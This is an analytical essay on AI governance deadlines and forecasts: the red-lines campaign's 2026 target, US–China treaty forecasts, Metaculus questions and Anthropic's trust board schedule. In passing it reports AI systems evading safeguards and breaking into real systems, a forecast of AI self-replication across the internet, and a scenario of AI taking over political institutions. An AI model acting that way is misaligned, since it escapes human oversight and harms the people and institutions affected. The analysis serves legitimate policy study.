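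The organisers chose the date based on how they expect the technology to develop. They argue that waiting will leave governments less room to intervene, and they cite a forecast that AI systems could become able to copy themselves and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. The end of 2026 falls just before that median. The organisers are backcasting from a danger instead of a goal. This method gives the date by which an agreement would be most useful, but it doesn't assess whether governments could reach one by then.

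A forecaster could have checked that in September 2025 with the durations used for the Council of Europe's convention. The campaign gave governments 15 months. Successful trade talks took 28 months on average in Moser and Rose's sample. If unfinished talks have the same chance of concluding each month, talks that opened on launch day would have had about a 41% chance of finishing in time. An "operational" agreement presumably also has to be in force, and the median wait for that was 1.86 years in Knowledge Ecology International's table. The chance of completing both stages within 15 months is then about 9%. Both samples leave out failures, and no government opened talks on launch day, so even 9% is too high.

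The organisers' answers to frequently asked questions describe a much easier finish. By the end of 2026, they suggest, one of two things could happen:

- Someone could initiate a General Assembly resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations.
- A group of willing states could issue a joint ministerial statement that launches negotiations for a binding treaty.

Either would start the work that governments would have to finish by the same date to meet the call. The OECD post uses a third wording, an "international political agreement", which could be non-binding. So the campaign has a demanding headline goal and at least two softer versions, and it has not said which one would count as success.

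The organisers also proposed, as interim steps, that governments endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and that the Geneva Dialogue then summarise an agreed list in July. Their record of the campaign's first months lists six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but no government endorsement of a list in India.

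### What governments had agreed by early December

Four joint texts or statements from the autumn of 2026 come closest.

| Date | Text | Governments | Closest thing to a red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | A proposal to "explore" an institution that could convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds |
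| 26 September | Statements after a US–China summit | United States and China | A channel for handling AI incidents |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Six at first, 18 by 23 November | A commitment to a common framework for testing models and managing their risks |
| 23 November | Bridgetown Call to Action | Participants in a summit in Barbados | None; it asks for investment in AI capacity |

The September call, published in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), also includes a demand that companies accept mandatory testing before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day later. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains the Paris text and its first signatories. Neither the United States nor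 China was among the first signatories of either call. Wu (2026) reports the two countries' agreement to set up their own channel in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The White House accord of 29 September is an agreement with companies, so it does not belong with these agreements between governments.

**On a strict reading, governments have missed the target.** None of the four texts bans anything or includes a way to enforce it. In theory, governments have until 31 December, but no negotiation under way could produce an enforceable agreement in less than four weeks.

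The target is still unmet, even in the organisers' softer version. None of the texts starts treaty negotiations. The closest is the September call, which is only a request that UN members explore an institution. A General Assembly resolution could still appear in December. The organisers wrote that a resolution "could be initiated", so they might count a draft from a single country.

**On a weak reading, where any joint political text is enough, governments had met the target by 21 September 2026, but they had also met it before the campaign began.** In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation that calls for bans on social scoring and mass surveillance with AI. In 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement in Seoul committing them to identify risk thresholds for frontier AI. A test that governments passed before the launch cannot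 measure what happened afterwards. A better weak test would require a new text that names at least one prohibited use or behaviour, and none of the four texts does.

It is also hard to credit the campaign with the texts that did appear. The Paris declaration lists the earlier initiatives it builds on, including the Seoul commitments and the September call, but not the red lines campaign. The leaders who signed in September cited AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and broken into real systems, as well as warnings from executives. Those reasons fit the argument in Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress may need a crisis. The campaign's workshops may have prepared some of the officials involved, but the public record does not show it.

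### Judging a campaign's deadline

The end of 2026 was a target date, so it would be unfair to say the organisers made a failed prediction. Many signatories may have thought an agreement unlikely but signed because they wanted one.

The campaign made other claims that can be tested. The organisers call red lines "feasible" because even rival states want to avoid disasters, and they say effective intervention will be harder after 2026. If governments agree on strong and workable red lines in 2029, the second claim will look doubtful. However, the organisers have not said what would count against it, and intervention could be harder by then but still possible.

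The case for naming a date is that it gives supporters something to organise around and forces governments to respond. The best example is the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, one of the precedents the organisers cite. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. Without that deadline, they might have spent years in the UN's disarmament talks, where a few states could block progress.

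The mine treaty is of limited help as a precedent for AI. Axworthy's government could host the negotiations and the signing, whereas CeSIA and The Future Society have to persuade a government to do so. The treaty reduced the use of mines elsewhere even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out, but red lines for frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out the countries where most of the leading developers are based. The mine treaty also took effect in March 1999, 29 months after Axworthy's invitation, so even this unusually fast process would have missed a 15-month deadline for an agreement in force.

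The objection is that deadlines become less effective if they are repeatedly missed. Governments learn that they can ignore them without consequences, and supporters and journalists take the next one less seriously. Autonomous weapons may be an example. In July 2023 Guterres asked governments to conclude a treaty on these weapons by 2026. On 24 November 2026 he was still urging governments to start negotiating, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

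Nobody seems to have measured this loss of credibility, and attention to AI has grown despite the missed date. At the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The technology itself surely caused most of that rise, so the rise does not show that deadlines are harmless.

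Campaigners could avoid part of the problem by recording a forecast alongside the target. For example, they might ask for an agreement by the end of 2026 and note that they give it a 5% chance. Publishing such a low number could discourage supporters, but they could release it after the deadline. Readers would then know whether the campaigners had misjudged governments or had asked for more than they expected to get.

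### Guterres's one-year target

On 23 November 2026, at the summit in Barbados, Guterres set another date. He gave member states a year to draw up a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also gives the one-year deadline. But the UN's own news service, in the article that allAfrica carried, quotes him as asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework. Governments could begin discussions within weeks, so the two versions need separate milestones:

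**Talks** is the statement that, by the end of 23 November 2027, the UN General Assembly has adopted a decision that opens intergovernmental negotiations on a framework for managing AI risks. **Framework** is the statement that, by the end of the same day, the General Assembly has adopted such a framework, which is open to all member states and gives a body independent of AI developers the task of overseeing it. The test for both is the official text of the resolution or decision, as the UN has published it by 31 December 2027.

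The first milestone requires a formal decision because otherwise anyone could count the second Dialogue, in May 2027, as the start of discussions. The second milestone does not require a binding treaty, since Guterres did not ask for one. A framework that sixty countries agreed to outside the UN would not meet it, which seems right for a "globally inclusive" text.

The General Assembly took about 11 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the resolution that created the panel and the Dialogue. Leaders had already endorsed both bodies, and the resolution imposed no rules on anyone. Guterres is asking for more in about the same time. His proposed framework would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. A resolution with general principles is plausible within a year. Independent oversight is much less likely,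 because either the United States and China would have to let outsiders examine their companies' models, or the other members would have to go ahead without those two countries. An AFP report in The Express Tribune describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" because of their rivalry.

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, before the November 2027 date arrives, and the UN had not yet selected his successor when he spoke. He said he would advise that person that humanity needed to control AI properly to keep control of its world. The new secretary-general could adopt the date, replace it or drop it. Whether they mention it in their first speeches on AI will be an early sign of its prospects.

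## Forecasts of an AI agreement between the United States and China

Global rules for AI would achieve little without the United States and China, so forecasters have tried to estimate when the two governments might reach an agreement. Forecasters have no direct precedent to work from, because the two countries have never agreed to limit how companies develop AI.

### Splitting the event into steps

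A forecast published in 2023 gets around this by dividing the event into steps, some of which have precedents. Under the agreement in question, governments would ban training runs, the computing-heavy process that produces an AI model, that were likely to create a powerful system its developers could not control. Inspectors and features built into chips would check compliance, and members would keep advanced chips away from countries that did not join.

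The forecast has four steps:

1. **Awareness.** The United States and China have a "risk awareness moment", after which influential people are so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible, though not certain. The forecaster thought it 90% likely that the agreement would need such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries.
2. **Negotiation.** If that moment comes, the two countries negotiate seriously in 40% of possible worlds.
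3. **Signature.** In those worlds, they sign about four years after the moment, with a 90% interval of two to eight years.
4. **Effect.** Within six months of signature, there is a 70% chance that the agreement is fully in force or that countries mostly follow it informally.

The 40% is the rounded product of two guesses. The forecaster gave a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would informally agree on what they wanted, and a 70% chance that they would then open serious talks with China, which makes 42%. Both guesses assume that the general public in both countries is also alarmed, and that at least ten people work full time on promoting the agreement. Talks count as "serious" only if they would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first, so the 70% already accounts for the risk of a breakdown over issues such as inspections.

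The forecaster looked for data on how often proposed international agreements are concluded and found none, so the 40% is a personal judgement. The four years have more behind them. They start from a weighted average of five groups of past agreements:

| Past agreements | Weight | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the US and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
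| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 years |

The average across the five groups of agreements is 4.5 years. The forecaster lowered it to four, mainly because they expected frightened governments to hurry. Without the inspection agreements, the average would be 3.3 years. Those agreements are also timed differently, from the day a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the day its inspection agreement took effect, while the timing for the other groups ends at signature. Some agreements belong to more than one group, so the data are less varied than five groups would suggest.

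### Whether there would be enough time

An agreement is useful only if it arrives before AI has become too powerful or too entrenched for governments to control. The 2023 forecast did not include an estimate of when that would happen. A second researcher tried to estimate it later that year and put the chance of having enough time at 40% or more.

The follow-up first estimates a 44% probability that the risk awareness moment had already arrived among policy elites in the United States. The evidence for this included warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Senate testimony by the heads of AI companies, while the evidence against it included the lack of political will for drastic measures. For China, which had already regulated algorithms and raised human control of AI at the UN, the estimate is 54% in the summary and 57% in the main text. If the moment had not yet come, the researcher gave it a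 60% chance of coming by 2026.

The next question was when an agreement would stop being useful. The researcher considered three ways this could happen:

- AI systems become so efficient that controlling chips no longer constrains them (20–40% likely).
- AI systems take over political institutions, probably within a year of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could push world economic growth above 20% a year.
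- The economy comes to depend on AI so heavily that regulating it is too costly (60–80% likely, and perhaps two years before transformative AI).

The follow-up relies on a literature review for its estimates of when transformative AI will arrive: a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2045 and 90% by some date after 2070.

The researcher offered the final 40% as a best guess without showing how the parts produce it, but a rough reconstruction gives a similar figure. If the moment comes at the end of 2026, four years of negotiation lead to a signature at the end of 2030, and inspections are in place by the end of 2031. If economic dependence closes the window two years before transformative AI, the agreement is in time only if transformative AI arrives after 2033. Drawing a straight line between the review's 2025 and 2045 figures gives a 74% chance of that. Multiplying this by the 60% chance of the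 moment itself gives 44%.

The follow-up's figure of "at least 40%" is the chance that governments would have time for an agreement, not the chance that they make one. It does not include the 40% chance of serious negotiations. Multiplying the two gives a 16% chance of an agreement that arrives in time.

### Turning the steps into a calendar date

The same numbers can be used to estimate the chance of an agreement by a given year. If the moment has a 60% chance of coming by the end of 2026 and a 40% chance of being followed by serious negotiations, the chance of both is 24%. If the time to signature has a median of four years and a 90% interval of two to eight, about 25% of such negotiations finish within three years and 95% within eight. Multiplying these shares by 24% gives a 6% chance of a signed agreement before 2030 and a 23% chance before 2035.

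These results exclude moments that come after 2026, and including them would raise the later figure. The results also treat the follow-up's 60% as if it covered the public as well as elites in both countries, which makes them too high.

Both results are proportional to the probability of the first step, the risk awareness moment. If that probability was 30%, both results halve, however good the research on negotiating times is. The first step is also the hardest to check, because nobody has written a resolution criterion for it, so two observers can look at the same speeches and disagree about whether it has happened. A chain also counts only the route its author thought of, so this one leaves out a modest deal between two governments that are only mildly worried.

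Multiplying is legitimate as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, as the 40% does. Timing is harder to handle, because the same cause can bring several dates forward at once. Rapid AI progress would probably alarm politicians sooner, but it would also leave them less time. Take two equally likely worlds, with invented dates:

| | Awareness moment | Agreement no longer useful | Years available |
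|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 2027 | 2030 | 3 |
| Slow progress | 2035 | 2050 | 15 |
| Average | 2031 | 2040 | 9 |

A forecaster who uses the averages assumes that nine years are available for a four-year negotiation, and concludes that serious talks have a 97% chance of finishing in time. Averaging the chances for the two worlds instead gives 62%. The forecaster's error is largest in the fast world, where an agreement is most urgent and the talks have only a 25% chance of finishing in time.

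### What a small crowd thought

Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit probabilities and receive scores, has two questions on the subject. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is about a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development", with separate answers for 2030, 2035 and 2040. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is instead about whether such a treaty will "be signed by the US and China before the following years". The October 2025 figures for both come from *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus page that lists related questions.

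| Question | Month | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | January 2025 | 35% | 59% |
| Signed | October 2025 | 26% | 40% |
| Party | July 2025 | 19% | 30% |
| Party | October 2025 | 16% | 25% |

In October, the gaps between the figures for signature and the figures for being a party were 10 and 15 points. Comparing the January figures for signature with the October figures for being a party gives gaps of 19 and 34 points, but about half of that comes from the difference in months.

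A gap in this direction makes sense, because governments can sign a treaty and never ratify it. The United States and China have both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but neither has ratified it. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense also needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting.

The October gap may even be too small. Together, the two crowds' forecasts imply that if both countries had signed a treaty by the cut-off date, there was about a 62% chance (16 divided by 26, or 25 divided by 40) that both would already be bound by it. That is optimistic for a treaty that might be only a year or two old by then and would need Senate approval.

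The titles leave other terms undefined. An executive agreement, which a US president can conclude without the Senate, might or might not count as a "treaty". A duty to report large training runs would "monitor" development, but a hotline for accidents probably would not. Participants who interpret these terms differently will give different probabilities even if they agree about politics.

Few people answered either question, also. The signature question had 19 forecasters in January 2025 and 26 in October, and the other question had 22, whereas 627 people had forecast when AI systems would be able to write programs that can program AI. Suppose individual answers to the treaty questions had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for such an uncertain subject. The difference between the averages of two separate groups of 22 and 26 people would then have a standard error of about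 7 points. The 10-point gap for 2030 could easily be due to chance, while the 15-point gap for 2035 is barely large enough to suggest a real difference. This is only a rough guide, because Metaculus shows medians that favour recent forecasts, and many of the same people may have answered both questions.

The small number of forecasters may also explain part of the fall from 59% to 40% in nine months. Seven more people had joined by October, and a few newcomers can shift the median of 26 forecasts a lot. Political news may also have contributed to the fall.

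The crowd put the chance of a signature before 2030 at 26%, compared with 6% in the chained forecast. The two are close for the following five years, over which the crowd added 14 percentage points and the chained forecast adds 17. The crowd was considering a broader category of treaty, including weak monitoring agreements that could be ready in a year, while the chained forecast counts only a strict agreement that takes about four years.

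### Waiting for a window

Both methods assign probabilities to calendar years. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments reach agreements when their interests shift, and that good proposals make little difference until then. His argument is a reason to doubt that years are the right unit for these forecasts.

Leicht's main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the leading naval powers limited their battleships. The powers had kept building warships at great expense for four years after the First World War ended in 1918. In his account, the treaty became possible once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. The conference took less than three months, so knowing how long naval negotiations usually last would have done little to help a forecaster in 1919 predict when the treaty would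 come.

Leicht gives three reasons why AI has no such window yet:

- **Interests.** The United States can regulate its own companies without help from abroad, and inspections would expose secrets that both powers guard closely.
- **Beliefs.** Governments disagree about how important AI will be, so they also disagree about what an agreement is worth.
- **Speed.** Governments' views of AI change faster than diplomats can negotiate. A draft that begins with deepfakes and copyright may be obsolete once leaders start to see AI as a military matter.

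He expects agreements to come after a shock, such as an AI-assisted attack or an arms race that has become too expensive. They would be narrow, and leaders would settle them at hurried summits. His model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country and which China and Russia supported. The United States left that deal three years later, which shows how fragile such agreements can be.

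In March 2026, Chatham House likewise argued that progress may require a crisis. Its examples include AI failures that freeze financial markets and autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response.

A crisis may be necessary for an agreement but not sufficient. COVID-19, one of the precedents that Chatham House examines, killed millions of people, yet the World Health Organization's members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. Washington and Moscow moved faster after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, agreeing on a hotline eight months later and signing a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963. This may be because the two governments could settle those matters between themselves, which would be encouraging for a US–China deal, but two cases can't establish this.

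If the argument is right, a forecast should be conditional, with a trigger in place of a start date. For example:

> The **trigger** is met if, by the end of 2028, the US and Chinese governments have both publicly blamed an AI system for an incident that killed at least 100 people or caused at least $10 billion in damage. The **forecast** is that they will then sign, within 24 months of the second government's statement, a treaty that limits or monitors AI development.

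Suppose two analysts both give this treaty a 30% chance of being signed if the trigger occurs and a 3% chance over a similar period if it doesn't. One thinks the trigger has a 20% chance of occurring and the other 60%, so their overall forecasts are 8% and 19%. They disagree only about how likely an accident is, but if each gave only a single calendar forecast, they would seem to disagree about diplomacy.

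A conditional forecast can't be scored if its trigger never occurs, and most triggers on a long list won't occur. The window argument also becomes impossible to refute if people identify windows afterwards, because they can then decide whether a window was open by checking whether an agreement was signed. The thresholds of 100 deaths and $10 billion are arbitrary, but they prevent this.

A roadmap can keep ordinary dates for some milestones. For example, it could set a date for drafting an agreement and make signing it depend on a trigger event. Chatham House wants governments to draft crisis agreements in advance and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays, for a later stage of approval. Leicht similarly recommends having short, modular proposals ready "in the drawer".

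### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

The talks between Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, in the autumn of 2026 are a first test of these forecasts. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. This looks like the start of a window, or of a risk awareness moment.

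The two governments had already held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Their officials had met earlier, in Geneva in May 2024, to discuss AI risks. During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' differing dates for their next exchange. The White House expected it "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026", so a meeting on 20 October would have fit only the White House's wording.

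On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to lead the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned there that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

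The next day, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that this applies to "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also, in the same interview, that it applies only to the launch of a "major military operation". The narrower version would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets once a commander had started the operation. The new understanding extends one from November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

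| Milestone | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dialogue begins | First session held in September |
| Next exchange, due by or in November | Leaders discussed AI on 19 November; no separate session reported |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September; staffing and procedures not public in mid-November |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent |
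| Limits on developing or training AI | None |

The governments met the November date if a conversation between the two presidents counts as an exchange under the dialogue. A strict grader would wait for either government to confirm a separate session.

The incident channel needs two milestones, one for the agreement and one for a working connection. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Washington–Moscow hotline was working 71 days after the two governments agreed on it in June 1963. For the AI channel, 71 days from the end of Xi's visit on 25 September was 5 December.

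These results fit Leicht's argument fairly well. The agreements are narrow, the presidents made them in person, and none requires inspections or slows a company. The two sides' interests have not changed much either. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip limits among several threats to the improvement in relations.

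The two governments agreed on a channel for AI emergencies before suffering one on the scale Leicht describes, which counts against his view that meaningful preventive agreements were nearly impossible. He could answer that such a channel is not meaningful governance. Whether that is fair depends on how the channel performs in its first serious incident.

The steps of the 2023 forecast are harder to grade. Xi has been cautious about AI in public, but *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has "repeatedly dismissed fears" that AI could threaten humanity. A generous grader could say that the risk awareness moment has arrived among Chinese leaders and many American officials. A strict one would say that it has not, because drastic measures are still not possible in Washington. Either way, the next step has not happened. The United States has not agreed with its allies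 on what to ask of China, and it was not among the first signatories of either call for AI safety that allied governments issued in the autumn. The United States and China are not negotiating limits on training in their current talks.

The talks do not settle the Metaculus questions either. The two countries have not signed a treaty on AI, and an incident channel does not control or monitor AI development. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue. A treaty on AI development is very unlikely there, but the two governments could plausibly publish a procedure for the incident channel.

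### How far ahead to trust such forecasts

The Metaculus questions run to 2040, and forecasters rarely learn how well they do over such long periods. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and Chen, 2023) is one of the few tests. It scored estimates that experts made in 1988 and 1997 of the chance that certain events would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 25-year periods ended in 2013 and 2022.

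The researchers chose two subjects that change slowly, to give the experts a fair chance. One was which states would acquire nuclear weapons, and the other was changes to national borders. The researchers compared specialists in each subject with generalists, who were experts in something else.

Specialists did better than generalists on proliferation, but not on borders. Accuracy declined for both subjects as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster for borders, where specialists had no advantage even in the short run. Accuracy therefore depends on the subject as well as the length of the forecast. A roadmap author can check whether specialists in a subject beat well-informed outsiders over five years. If they don't, there is little reason to trust them over twenty-five.

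A likely explanation is that a nuclear weapons programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, which take years to build and which specialists can recognise, whereas borders can change suddenly. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia all broke up within five years of 1988, after decades in which European borders had hardly moved.

One or two rare events can also change the scores from 25 years of forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated their results for histories that did not happen. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

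A strict AI treaty between rival powers would need inspectors, technical methods for checking chips and probably years of talks, all of which specialists could see coming. A summit deal after a disaster would be harder to foresee, like the collapse of a state. Forecasts that a strict treaty is not close therefore deserve more trust than forecasts about a summit deal. With no negotiations under way in December 2026, a specialist can be confident that no strict treaty will be in force by the end of 2027. No similar evidence supports a precise figure for 2035, and the crowd's estimate for that year moved by 19 points between January and October 2025.

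## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its schedule for board seats

A company can create an oversight body without waiting for a parliament or a foreign government. In 2023 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, gave a new trust the right to choose some of the company's directors, increasing to a majority within four years. The trust gained the right to choose a majority early, after about 18 months, but its appointees did not make up a majority of the board until 17 months later.

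### What the trust holds

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in Delaware whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But normally only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so nobody outside the company can hold them to that balance. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in September 2023, presents the trust as a way to make directors answer to someone without a financial stake.

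The trust owns a special class of shares called Class T, which the trust's legal designers describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). These shares let the trust elect and remove certain directors, but they carry no claim on profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business. They also require the company to warn the trust before some major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the company's shares.

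The trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and hold no equity, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's board chose the first five, and the trustees elect their own successors. The original group came from policy research, global health, AI safety and charity management. By October 2026 the only original trustee left was Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, the other trustees were the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. The fifth place had been empty since August.

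### A funding trigger with a last date

Anthropic's 2023 description only outlines the schedule. The trust's seats would "phase in according to time- and funding-based milestones", and the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years "in any event". The details are in the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the policies of AI companies, obtained it from Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* in June 2024. The board then had five seats, and the trust would be entitled to elect two directors from July 2024 and three from November 2024.

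The last of these steps would take effect on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition brought the trust's majority forward by about 30 months, to November 2024. Eight months before that, in March 2024, Amazon had invested a further $2.75 billion.

The European Commission proposed a similar design for the AI Act's high-risk duties, with a trigger that could only bring the start date forward. Anthropic's trigger was easier to define because it used a fixed sum, $6 billion, while the Commission's depended on whether standards were "adequate". But Anthropic's trigger still required a formal finding by the board, and outsiders could not tell when the board had made it. A forecaster who had read only the 2023 description would probably have expected the trust to gain its majority in 2027.

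Anthropic phased in the trust because it believed that a young company works best with few overseers, and that its effects on society grow as it matures. Money raised is a rough measure of that growth. Tying the schedule to it also meant that each large investment brought forward the date when investors and founders would lose the right to elect most of the board.

### From the right to the appointment

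The trust used its rights long after it received them. The table matches directors to seats in the order Anthropic announced them.

| Step | Power arose | Director announced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | September 2023 (planned) | Jay Kreps, May 2024 | 8 months |
| Second of five seats | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, May 2025 | 10 months |
| Third of five seats, a legal majority | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, February 2026 | 15 months |
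| Fourth seat, after the board grew to seven | Not known | Vas Narasimhan, April 2026 | 17 months after the right to a majority |
| Replacement for Kreps | May 2026 | None by 7 October 2026 | At least 4 months |

The first director was also late under an older plan. Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021, and that version was due to elect its first director in 2023.

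Because the board had grown, Liddell's arrival gave the trust only three of the six directors, short of a majority. The arrival of Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave it four of seven. That majority lasted about a month, until Kreps resigned in May 2026. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. As loops pointed out in October, Amodei can break a tied vote.

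Under earlier versions of the certificate, the Trust could fill all its seats and still lack the votes to approve certain decisions. These decisions, listed in a confidential agreement, needed approval from either the director elected by investors or at least 61% of all directors. The Trust's three directors would make up only 60% of a five-member board. The certificate in force in October 2026 no longer had this rule.

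A forecast of the next appointment could start from the median of the three measured gaps, which is 10 months. At that pace, the trust would fill Kreps's seat in March 2027. But three gaps are a very small sample, and the company's stock market listing gave the trust a new reason to act sooner.

### What the listing changed

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after it raised a record $81.3 billion. The listing left the trust's main power in place. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, says that directors elected by the trust "together will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of the board. "Authorized members" refers to all board seats, including any that are vacant.

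The bigger change was in who elects the minority of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two (Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president) and investors with preferred shares elected one. Under the filing, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including those elections. As long as that share exists, the founders can choose these directors and outvote stock-market investors on other general matters.

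The filing also contains a milestone that has a trigger but no date. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms once most of the co-founders have left and the Class F share is gone. This would make it harder for shareholders to replace directors quickly. Reuters also noted that the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, which exempt it from needing an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

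News coverage in the weeks before the listing would have confused anyone checking the schedule. On 21 October, Kahn wrote that the trust could elect a growing share of the board "and eventually a majority", although it had held the right to a majority for almost two years. A day later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust had four of the seven seats and could block important company decisions. Anthropic had described a right to notice in 2023, so the trust would probably have to block most decisions through its directors.

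### The case against the trust

Critics have concentrated on secrecy, on the power of shareholders to change the trust, and on slow appointments.

Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) argues that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. The company had disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large. The certificate later gave him some figures. From November 2025, shareholders could approve a change to the trust's rights in either of two ways:

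- holders of 85% of all voting shares, leaving out the trust's own, agree to it
- holders of 75% of the founders' voting shares, half of the earliest preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares agree to it

Before that date, 75% of all voting shares, or simple majorities of the three groups, would have been enough for shareholder approval. Three quarters of the directors also had to agree. On a full board of five with three trust directors, at least two of the trust directors therefore had to agree.

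In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said shareholders needed a "failsafe" because such structures are rarely right at the first attempt. The shareholder majorities required to use it would rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. The certificate is consistent with that account, and Stein-Perlman later wrote that he tentatively found the thresholds very reasonable.

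He was less satisfied about the trust agreement, the contract that governs the trustees, which Anthropic had not published. It was still unpublished when loops examined the company's structure in October 2026. loops found nothing in the newer certificate that would let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the agreement. A second unpublished contract, the voting agreement, might require the trust to appoint directors in a certain way. The place to start looking for answers is the exhibits to the registration statement, where American companies file their charters and important contracts.

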